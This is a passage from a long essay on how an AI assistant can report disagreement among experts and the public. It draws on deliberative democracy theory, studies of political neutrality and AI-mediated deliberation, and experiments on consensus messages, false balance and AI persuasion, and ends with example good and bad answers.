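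An adviser in this tradition would describe a moral disagreement without treating either side as confused, and would point out which arguments depend on a particular faith. It should still include those arguments, because public reason is a rule for citizens who are justifying laws to each other, and a user trying to understand the euthanasia debate needs to know why many believers oppose euthanasia. Figures can show that most Christians and most secular people accept toleration, but they don't show whether each group has moral reasons for accepting it, which an overlapping consensus also requires.

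Dryzek and Niemeyer object that Waldron's examples all come from varieties of liberalism, and that Rawls counts people as reasonable only if they accept basic liberal principles. An assistant that promises to cover "all reasonable views" has a similar problem if its developers judge what is reasonable by the standards of their own tradition.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), base their theory on reciprocity, the principle that people who make a binding decision must justify it to those who have to live with it, in terms they could accept. A councillor who bans cars owes a reason to a resident who can't walk far. "Half the city wants it" is a poor reason, but "you will get a permit to drive to your door" might be acceptable. An assistant advising the councillor should work out who would bear the costs and what the councillor could say to them. The councillor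 also needs to know how residents divide, because the council will have to vote if discussion doesn't settle the dispute. Reciprocity therefore supports reporting both the reasons and how many people hold each view.

### Reasons without numbers

Listing the reasons for each view without saying how many people hold it can create false balance, which is an ethical problem as well as a factual one. A reader who thinks doctors are evenly divided about a treatment, when nearly all recommend it, may refuse it and become ill. False balance also gives a small group more influence than its evidence or support justifies.

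From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting viewpoints. *AI's Political Architecture* describes the worry that such neutrality gives equal time to fringe views, and adds that many people believe the rule led stations to avoid controversial topics altogether.

An unfamiliar view often takes longer to explain, so giving each view space in proportion to its support solves only part of the problem. If 5% of geologists hold an unusual theory, one sentence in twenty may not be enough for a reader to understand it. An assistant can explain each view at whatever length it needs and say separately how many people hold it and how strong the evidence is. Readers then have less reason to mistake a long explanation for wide support.

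Reading a range of views takes effort, and users may have wanted only two sentences. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, accept that an answer covering every position would be overwhelmingly long, and they suggest a cutoff from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for k positions and the population has n people, any like-minded group of at least n/k people should find its position in the answer.

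In the city that divides 50/30/20 over car-free streets, an answer with room for three positions has a threshold of 33%, so only the largest group is sure of a place. With room for five, the threshold is 20% and all three positions qualify. But this rule is based only on the number of people who hold a view, not the quality of their arguments, so it would exclude Mill's single dissenter. An assistant could use the cutoff to decide which views it always includes, and still add a rare view with a strong argument. It can also keep the first answer short and offer more detail to users who want it.

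### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose that people who still disagree about the answer can usefully agree on which positions and considerations are legitimate. They call this meta-consensus, and it can apply to values, beliefs or preferences.

| Kind | What people still disagree about | What they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Which value should come first | The competing values are legitimate |
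| Epistemic | What a policy would do | The competing beliefs are credible and relevant |
| Preference | Which option is best | Which options are acceptable and how to compare them |

Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through a World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia. They found three groups with different views about its future.

| Group | Most important value | Belief about the road | Preference |
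|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The community's needs | It helps the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It helps the environment, for instance by attracting tourists who then care about the forest | Keep it |

A survey of preferences would group the Pragmatists with the Optimists. Yet the Optimists share their main value with the Preservationists and disagree with them only about the road's effects. Good evidence that the road damages the forest might therefore change the Optimists' minds but have little effect on the Pragmatists. A user who sees only how many people want to keep the road can't tell that some of the dispute depends on evidence.

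A citizens' jury of twelve people later discussed the road. At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors, and by the end seven wanted to close the road. The other five still disagreed, but the jurors had come to see the real choice as between closing the road and keeping it open in any form. Agreement on what the choice is makes a vote harder to manipulate, because nobody can change the winner by splitting one option into several.

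Meta-consensus is also possible when people dislike each other's whole way of life. In Colorado, the 60 to 70 people who met to advise the state government on HIV policy included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. The activists saw HIV as a public health issue, the Christians saw it as a moral one, and each side rejected the other's description. Neither side converted the other, but they eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods had to suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives", and accepted both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material aimed at gay men. After the agreement, the mediator suggested that everyone go home when an argument nearly broke out about whether being gay was a choice.

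An assistant could use the same structure for the car-free centre. It might report that both sides care about clean air and about access for people who can't walk far, but disagree about which matters more and about what happened to shops in other cities. This takes only a few lines and shows the user where to look for evidence. But the summary has to be true of the people it describes. Veri (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?*, reports on a comparison of 60 language models with 190 citizens who had taken part in deliberations on topics such as climate change and migration. It found that a plausible answer from a model doesn't guarantee good reasoning behind it. An assistant's account of a dispute is more reliable if its structure comes from what people said in surveys or discussions.

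Any meta-consensus also excludes some views. Dryzek and Niemeyer would leave out Nazi values and crackpot science, and they would reject factual claims that rest only on research by partisans, such as climate scepticism paid for by fossil fuel companies. The test for partisan research is too blunt for an assistant, because company funding is a reason for suspicion but doesn't make a result false, and the assistant can often examine the study itself.

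### Letting both sides judge the answer

Deciding what to include is easier if the people concerned can say whether an answer treats them fairly. Under the test Stray calls maximum equal approval, an assistant should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side approve of, while keeping approval equal between the sides. Stray rejects the simpler idea of training an assistant never to change anyone's mind about politics, because such an assistant would have to hide good arguments.

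In the formal version, s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval of an answer y. The test first removes any answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The answers that are left form the Pareto frontier. From these, it picks the one with the smallest gap |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|. Here are some invented figures for a question about banning cars:

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
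|---|---|---|
| Argues for the ban | 80% | 30% |
| Leans towards the ban | 72% | 55% |
| Gives each side a paragraph | 66% | 64% |
| Declines to discuss it | 40% | 40% |
| Argues against the ban | 32% | 78% |

Both sides approve equally of a refusal to discuss the ban, but both prefer the answer that gives each side a paragraph, so the test rules out the refusal. Of the four remaining answers, the two-paragraph answer has the smallest approval gap, at 2 points.

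Stray and colleagues tried this with 7,434 Americans on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts and collected answers from five companies' models. They also had GPT 5.4 write one-sided answers for each side and balanced answers with one short paragraph per side. On a scale from 0 to 1, the balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and less than 0.5 with the other. The balanced answer won the test on 60% of the issues.

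These scores are average ratings, not percentages of people. "Neither agree nor disagree" counted as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, so the typical reaction to a balanced answer was mild approval. The averages also hide some strong objections. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". The study is good evidence that many people will accept an answer that includes their opponents' arguments, but it didn't test whether they would also want to know how many people hold each view.

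The test works badly when one side rejects established facts. Vaccines don't cause autism, but suppose people disagree about whether they do. An accurate answer might get 85% approval from people who accept the science and 15% from those who reject it. An answer claiming that vaccines cause autism might get 10% and 85%, and one that calls the evidence "mixed" might get 50% from each. No answer gets higher approval than another from both sides, so the test picks the "mixed" answer, which is false.

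Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect people to object to misleading arguments, which should push the winning answer towards the truth. In the vaccine example, half of those who accept the science do disapprove of the "mixed" answer. But the other side objects even more to the accurate one, and the test treats the two objections alike.

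A better procedure would discard inaccurate answers before applying the test. It could then choose between a blunt correction (85% and 15% approval) and an equally accurate answer that also explains why some parents became worried (82% and 30%). The second has the smaller gap. Approval ratings can't establish which facts are correct, so someone still has to judge the evidence.

Equal approval may also favour the status quo. If one side already has more power, treating both sides alike can help preserve its advantage, an objection Stray and colleagues take from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon. They reply that less powerful groups are often small, and that the test gives a small group as much influence as a large one. They add that people will stop using a source that openly favours their opponents, and that the two sides often disagree about which has more power.

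The first reply doesn't help a large group that has little power, or people the survey never reaches. If foreign workers can't take part in a survey about their own wages, an answer can win equal approval without any of them having judged it. An answer that compares only the proposals before parliament also leaves out people who want something else. An assistant can reduce but not remove this bias by looking for the views of those affected and for proposals outside the official list. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, and one method it lists is to attach a description of an answer's bias to the answer.

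### When someone asks for advice

A user who asks "should I vote for the ban?" may find a survey of opinion evasive. Some participants in the study by Stray and colleagues wanted answers that took a position. One liked an answer on gun control because it stated a view immediately "without trying to sugar-coat it".

An assistant that declines to choose a side can still help by asking what matters most to the user or by giving conditional advice. For example, someone who cares mainly about air quality has good reason to vote for the ban if trials elsewhere cut pollution, while someone who cares mainly about a relative's access to the hospital should check the exemptions first. The user can see which of their own priorities this advice depends on.

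The deliberative theories also apply less strongly to personal decisions. Gutmann and Thompson argue that people must give reasons for a law because it binds others. Someone choosing between two treatments for a bad knee imposes nothing on others, and a recommendation with a short explanation may serve them better than a history of the dispute among surgeons. Even in politics, Habermas's account lets people state a conclusion, as long as they give reasons and others can reply. An assistant that gives its own judgement with reasons can meet that standard in a single conversation, but it is harder to say whether it should do so in millions of conversations.

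### A statement that the group approves

An AI system can help a group write a statement that its members endorse, instead of listing their opinions or choosing between them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built such a system, the Habermas Machine, at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a paragraph of opinion. One language model used these paragraphs to draft many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election to pick the leading drafts. Members then ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce revised statements for a final vote.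 The process took about 15 minutes per question.

To compare the system with people, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups act as mediator, with training and a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine would do better than an experienced mediator.

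The discussions also changed some opinions. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, as it would if one group in five moved from a 3–2 split to 4–1 and the others stayed the same. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

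This result complicates the case for simply showing people a range of views, since reading them didn't bring people closer to agreement. But deliberation has other aims, and Mill would have been satisfied if people understood their opponents better and still disagreed.

Minority opinions influenced the statements. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Members' own opinions moved somewhat more towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

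The researchers repeated the process with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one heard no expert testimony. The machine doesn't check facts either, so a group whose members all believe something false can endorse a false statement.

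Several critics think the system misunderstands deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it simplifies the process and gives people a secondary role. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never said a discussion should be organized to reach consensus. A system trained to maximize endorsement may therefore steer people towards agreement when a clearer account of why they disagree would be most useful.

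*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out a more technical problem, which is that the voting rule, the Schulze method, lets a narrow majority override a minority. Suppose three of five members slightly prefer statement A to statement B, and the other two find A unacceptable. The rule uses only the order in which each person ranks the statements, so A wins, although B would be a better statement of common ground. In their follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) defend rankings because people could exaggerate if strength of feeling counted. They also say that developers could change the rule to give minorities more influence.

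The same follow-up acknowledges other limits of the system. People may misreport their opinions to influence the result, and those who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out a decision together. In a very large group, maximizing endorsement could produce short, bland statements. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements in stages. Anyone could inspect the statements at each stage. But a view held by one person at every table, or 100 people in all, could disappear at the first stage if each table's statement leaves out its only dissenter.

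The statements don't have to express agreement on the answer. Tessler and colleagues suggest the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which is close to Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus. An assistant could report such a statement as it would a survey, naming the group and saying how many members endorsed it. It shouldn't invent five citizens and announce what they agreed on, because the statement's authority comes from real people having been able to reject it.

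*Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI can combine thousands of opinions quickly, but participants still need time to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would reduce the work, but people wouldn't hear the arguments themselves, so they would miss the benefit Mill cared about most.

Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a chatbot that helped people reflect on their own views before a group discussion, without steering them or writing anything for the group. In an experiment with 1,173 Americans in groups of three, discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher in groups that used the chatbot than in groups that did no reflection. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical group that used the chatbot did better than about 62% of the groups that didn't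 reflect. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed.

### One verdict for very many people

A newspaper columnist who recommends a vote for the car ban competes with other columnists who recommend the opposite. If a million voters ask the same assistant and its verdict moves 2% of them in the same direction, it changes 20,000 votes. Habermas was already worried about mass media in the age of radio and television. The critic Alex Ross, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), recalls Habermas's warnings about a "homogeneous opinion climate" and a "fictional consensus".

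Competition between assistants may not help much if they lean the same way. Stray describes an experiment in early 2024 in which conversations with several models made Americans up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone, but had asked them to include their "own subjective thoughts". In the later study by Stray and colleagues, the default answers of four of the five companies' models were more popular with the liberal side.

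If many people relied on one verdict, the evidence that assistants use could also become weaker, because a majority is much less informative when many people copy the same source. If an assistant influenced residents' opinions on the car ban and later reported a survey of them, it would be partly reporting its own earlier answer, and the user would have no way to know.

This argument is strongest on disputed questions of value, where a vote is meant partly to collect people's own judgements. It has little force on settled questions of fact. People don't need a variety of answers about whether the Earth is flat, and a better hurricane forecast helps more people if everyone receives it.

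Giving each user a different verdict would avoid uniformity but could leave people without shared information. Stray and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to resolve anything, so they prefer one source that both sides trust to several that opposing groups use against each other. An assistant that shows everyone the same range of views provides some common ground without telling them all what to conclude. But its omissions would reach as many people as a single verdict would. If its usual summary of the car-free debate leaves out the night-shift workers who have no bus home, a million people may vote without having thought about them.

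## How readers respond to consensus, disagreement and AI verdicts

The arguments for reporting a single number and for reporting a range of views both depend on how readers use the answer. Experiments can test this, but they measure several outcomes, and an answer can improve one while making another worse. Someone who reads the volcano panel's five forecasts may understand the experts' views better, change their own estimate of the risk, trust the experts more or less, or make a better decision about whether to move away.

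Researchers often report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a typical person in one group scores higher than 69% of the other group. With a d of 0.1, the figure is 54%, and it takes a very large sample to distinguish an effect that small from no effect.

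### Figures for expert agreement

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov et al., 2024) studied 10,527 people. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another group also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither figure. Before the experiment, participants guessed on average that 85% of scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate, which was 12 points too low.

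Reading the 97% figure raised these guesses considerably (d = 0.47) but had much less effect on what people believed themselves. The d was 0.06 for the belief that climate change is real, 0.10 for the belief that humans cause it, and 0.05 for worry about it. For support for public action it was 0.02, and the evidence slightly favoured no effect.

The first result matters most for an assistant that reports opinion, because it shows that a single sentence can correct a mistaken idea of what experts think. The small changes in belief don't mean that the format failed, since many participants already believed in climate change, and a reader can understand what scientists think and still disagree. Support for a policy also depends on values, which a count of scientists doesn't address.

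Adding the 88% figure did not make people more likely to see climate change as a crisis. Their average guess was already 84%, so there was little to correct. Večkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade, since earlier studies found that even a little dissent weakens these messages. That would matter to a campaign trying to persuade people, but it gives an assistant no reason to leave out the other 12%.

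Večkalov and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses that similarly found that consensus messages had a fairly large effect on people's idea of the consensus (0.56) and small effects on their attitudes (0.09 to 0.12). *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a critique of an influential study in this field, however, lists one experiment in which consensus messages didn't change beliefs and another in which they didn't change support for climate policies. The second also found a backfire effect among Republicans whom the researchers classed as sophisticated.

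The 27-country test found no general backfire. People on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their guesses more than others, because they started further from the truth. But only 362 participants were American, too few to rule out a backfire in one small group of Republicans. The researchers recruited through social media, and 68% of participants had a degree. The messages were also about near-unanimous agreement on a question of fact. Readers may respond differently to a 55/45 split, or to figures about whether euthanasia should be legal.

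### One comment from each side

News reports often quote one expert on each side of an issue. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this misleads people even when they know how many experts hold each view. In three studies with 184 to 281 participants each, Americans estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, five that critics had praised and five that had divided them. Everyone saw how many critics had written positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative.

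Participants who read the two excerpts distinguished the praised films from the divisive ones less sharply (d = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 in the three studies). The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt first, which made them pay attention to it. In every study, though, they still scored the praised films at least 30 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the excerpts narrowed this gap by only 0.4 to 4.6 points.

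Koehler excluded people who hardly distinguished the two kinds of film, which may have hidden some of the confusion. Readers may also have learned from the excerpts how harsh the worst review was, so part of the change could have been reasonable.

The next study avoids most of that problem. Koehler showed 393 people how a panel of economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of them, such as the claim that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules (93% agreed, 2% disagreed). They were split on the other two, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% yes, 36% no). Again, some people also read one comment from each side.

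The comments made people see less agreement on the two statements with a strong consensus, and made little difference on the other two. One question was how likely two randomly chosen economists are to hold the same opinion. This has an exact answer that doesn't depend on the comments. For the carbon tax, it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. On this question too, people who read the comments distinguished less well between high and low agreement.

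On the high-consensus statements, they were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The order of the figures and the comments didn't matter. But people who read the supporter's comment first rated the agreement as a better basis for policy than those who read the opponent's first (3.25 versus 2.87 out of 5).

Readers who see the numbers still perceive a consensus, but two opposing quotations make it look weaker than it is. Everyone in Koehler's studies saw the numbers, so the studies can't show how much the numbers helped. Other work suggests that they do help. Northwestern University (2022) describes research in which false balance led audiences to doubt the consensus on climate change. Its *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that readers gave less weight to climate change deniers if they had also read a statement emphasizing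 experts' broad agreement.

Koehler deliberately chose topics on which few participants had strong opinions, but someone who already distrusts vaccines may dismiss the majority's comment or the figures. The studies measured what participants thought the experts believed, so they don't show whether false balance changed anyone's own opinion about a carbon tax.

### A range around a number

Experts can agree about a figure and still be unsure of it. Many scientists and officials worry that the public will trust them less if they admit this. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, on topics such as British unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some participants read only an estimate. Others also read a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000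 to maximum 1,555,000" unemployed, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

The pooled results of the four online experiments, compared with giving the estimate alone, were:

| Effect (Cohen's d) | Numerical range | Sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

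Readers who saw a range understood that the number was uncertain, and the source's reputation barely suffered. A sentence saying the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" hurt the source's reputation more, perhaps because readers had to imagine how much higher or lower. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than those who saw "116,000".

In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the 3.9% rate made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but didn't significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. In the experiment on migration, people who opposed immigration trusted the numbers less to begin with, but reacted to the range the same way as everyone else.

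A small loss of trust in a number isn't necessarily bad, since an uncertain number deserves less trust than an exact one. Readers also barely noticed how wide the range was, which is more worrying. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range, people judged the figure to be about equally uncertain. An assistant that reports "5% to 90%" may therefore need to add that this range is very wide.

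All these ranges came from one source with one agreed estimate, whereas panel members who give 5% and 90% contradict each other. Koehler found that people who read two conflicting reviews were less certain of their judgements than people who read two typical ones. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites earlier research in which disagreement among advisers sometimes improved people's accuracy but could also weaken their trust and confuse them. To separate the effect of conflict from that of uncertainty, an experiment would have to present the same figures in two ways, for instance as five experts' separate forecasts and as one range on which all five agree.

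### One-sided answers from an AI

People also move towards an AI's position on questions that have no correct answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), 304 Americans judged 12 controversial opinions from Reddit and 12 factual claims. They rated each one from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's response. They couldn't choose 50, so they had to take a side.

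On the opinions, the AI supported the participant's first answer half the time and opposed it the other half, so agreement with the AI began at 50.0%. It rose to 65.2%, which means people changed sides on at least 30% of the opinions where the AI opposed them. On the factual claims, where the AI was always right, agreement rose from 63.3% to 80.0%.

The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing an AI response. This matters less than it might seem for the opinions, because random changes would have moved as many people away from the AI as towards it, leaving agreement at 50%. But some participants may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

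The two increases are similar in size but mean different things. People became more accurate about the factual claims, although a less reliable AI could have misled them just as easily. For the opinions, the AI had arguments ready for both sides of every statement, and chance largely determined which side a participant read. The rise in agreement there shows that the AI influenced people, but not that their judgement improved.

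The AI's tone also affected ratings, which moved an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's side when it wrote neutrally (its default), 13.2 when it sounded very sure and 10.6 when it hedged. Participants misidentified which side the AI had taken in about one case in ten.

AI summaries at the top of search results may have similar effects on people who never asked for an opinion. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary emphasizing benefits, one emphasizing harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the direction they favored by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries emphasizing harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported (d just over 0.2 for each). Summaries emphasizing benefits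 had smaller effects on these two measures (d below 0.1), which were not statistically significant.

A summary at the top of the page affected readers' attitudes more than one in the middle, but it didn't have a larger effect on their intentions or policy support. The experiment shows that a one-sided summary influences people, but not that a balanced one would influence them less, because Xu and colleagues didn't test a summary that covered both benefits and harms.

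### Adding reasons to a verdict

An obvious remedy is to have the AI explain itself, so that readers can judge the verdict. Recent experiments on questions with correct answers are not encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly by themselves and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident, but accuracy was 48.8%. The AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would probably have done better by simply copying it. (The sample was small, with about 27 people judging by the reported statistics.)

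*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow the AI more often. Much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which may be why people's decisions got no more accurate.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining why the AI was unsure, instead of why it reached its verdict, made no significant difference to people's confidence. Among about 200 participants, confidence averaged 5.78 out of 7 with an explanation of the uncertainty and 5.70 with an explanation of the verdict. However, participants were less confident when the AI was less certain.

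These explanations all concerned the AI's own answer. Opposing arguments from people with different views could have another effect. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that reinforced a participant's opinion, opposed it or took a balanced position. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The study had only 83 participants and reports no clear difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots. Many users of the balanced chatbot also felt it supported their existing views, so people may trust a balanced answer partly because they notice the half they agree with.

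### Several AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba compared one AI adviser with a panel of several. In this part of the study, 260 Japanese participants each made 50 predictions about whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. For each one, they gave a first answer, read predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

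With three AIs instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dating. Accuracy on reoffending did not change significantly, and five AIs were no better than three.

The more informative comparison is between cases where three AIs all agreed and cases where they split two to one:

| | All three agreed | Two to one |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong at first, then switched to a correct majority** | | |
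| Income | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |
| **Right at first, and resisted a wrong majority** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A visible dissenter helped people who were already right keep their answers, but also made people who were wrong less likely to correct themselves. These effects roughly cancelled out. When participants initially disagreed with the AI majority, their final accuracy was slightly higher with unanimous panels on the income task and not significantly different on the other two.

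People are partly right to follow a unanimous panel more readily than a split one. If three advisers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time and a two-to-one verdict only 70%. Real AIs make some of the same mistakes as each other, so the 93% would be lower in practice. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign agreement at random, and the AIs probably agreed more often on easy cases, which could explain some of the difference in behaviour.

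When five AIs split three to two, people's accuracy did not improve significantly after they read the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and some participants did say that disagreement among the AIs confused them. But a one-vote margin is also weak evidence, so participants had less to gain from the advice.

Even panels of very good advisers will often split. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side in 61% of cases. A reader who takes any disagreement as a sign that nobody knows the answer would reject a great deal of good advice.

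Readers can be right to lose some confidence when advisers disagree. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority has a 94% chance of being right before anyone sees the votes. After an eight-to-six vote, the chance is 84%. An experiment that finds lower trust after a split therefore has to compare that trust with how much the advice deserved.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a single AI verdict with a display of how human opinion is divided. Tsuchiya and Baba come closest, but their participants saw AI predictions on questions with known answers. In the political neutrality study described earlier, Stray and colleagues measured whether people approved of balanced answers, not what they learned from them.

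A direct test would present one set of opinions in different formats. One group would read only a verdict, such as "about 35%". Other groups would read the full spread, the spread with the verdict, or the arguments on each side without numbers. A control group would answer the same questions twice without reading anything in between. The questions should include forecasts that will soon resolve, disputes among experts and conflicts of values, since no single measure works for all three.

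Where a good survey exists, the researchers could ask readers how they think opinion divides and compare their answers with the survey's figures. They could also score forecasts for accuracy with Brier scores. On questions of value there is no accuracy to measure, but they could randomly vary which side the verdict takes, as Wu and colleagues did, and see how far each format moves readers towards that side. They could also ask readers to explain the view they reject, and let people who hold that view judge the explanation.

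Researchers need to measure trust separately from whether readers accept an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses separate questions to ask participants whether an AI's answer is correct, how confident they are in that judgement and how much they trust the system. If some of the assistant's answers were reliable and others were not, researchers could see whether each format helps people tell them apart or just raises trust in every answer, which would be no improvement.

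An experiment could use the two groups of ten experts from the first section, one unanimous at 50% and the other split, to test whether seeing all ten forecasts improves people's decisions. Participants could bet small sums on the outcome, and before betting they could buy a study that shows which camp is right. The study is worth buying only if the group is split. If participants who see all ten forecasts buy it mainly for the split group, the display has improved their decisions.

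The experiment would need roughly 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.25, about the effect of the search summaries on attitudes. For the same chance of detecting a d of 0.10, the largest effect of the consensus message on personal beliefs, it would need nearly 1,600 per group, or about 8,000 people across all five groups. The researchers should also question participants again some weeks later, because a verdict may be easier to remember than a spread of opinion.

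## Writing the answer and checking it

An assistant rarely needs all the methods described so far for one question. If nobody seriously disagrees, it can just answer. Otherwise, these steps cover most cases:

1. Check that people disagree about the same thing. If the question mixes facts and values, split it.
2. For each part, choose the group whose opinions matter and name it.
3. Look for a survey or expert panel, and note who ran it and when. If there isn't one, give a rough estimate and call it an estimate, since models often misjudge how opinion divides.
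4. Calculate a pooled probability only if the question has a factual answer, people gave probabilities, and the user needs a number to act on.
5. Write the answer, with the main reasons as well as the figures.
6. Reread it as someone from each camp would. They should recognize their own view, and be able to tell which numbers people gave and which the assistant calculated.

### Three answers, good and bad

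These examples reuse the volcano, the car-free streets and the genetically modified crops from earlier sections. The surveys and other details in them are invented.

A user who lives near the volcano asks whether it will erupt in the next ten years.

> Experts disagree a lot about this. In March 2026 the regional observatory asked five volcanologists for the chance of an eruption within ten years, and they said 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The lower figures rest mostly on how rarely the volcano has erupted. The expert who said 90% thinks the ground is swelling because magma is rising, while the others think hot water could explain it. If you need one number for planning, I'd use about 35%. That is my average of the five answers, not a figure the panel agreed on.

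A bad answer would be "Experts put the chance of an eruption at 35%." No expert said 35%, and the user wouldn't learn that one of the five thinks an eruption is very likely or that the dispute is about what is making the ground swell.

Another user asks whether their city should expand its car-free streets.

> In the city's survey of 1,000 adults in May 2026, 50% wanted a broad expansion, 30% wanted an expansion with exemptions, and 20% wanted no change. People who want a broad expansion mostly mention clean air and safety. Those who want exemptions often agree, but worry about people who can't walk far. Opponents expect shops to lose customers. A trial could show what happens to the shops, but you would still have to decide how to weigh quiet streets against easy parking. If you tell me what matters most to you, I can explain how each option would affect it.

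A bad answer here would be "Yes, because 80% of residents want more car-free streets." The 80% combines two groups who want different things, and the answer treats a policy's popularity as proof that it is right. "There are good arguments on both sides" would also be a poor answer, because there are three positions and the user wouldn't learn how many people hold each.

A third user asks whether food from genetically modified crops is safe.

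> Yes, the evidence so far suggests that the genetically modified food now on sale is as safe as other food. In a 2025 survey of 600 plant scientists and toxicologists, 90% agreed, mostly pointing to feeding studies and decades of use. Most of the other 10% wanted longer studies or separate tests for each new crop, and few said that food now on sale is harmful. The public is more worried, and 60% of adults surveyed the same year thought this food was less safe.

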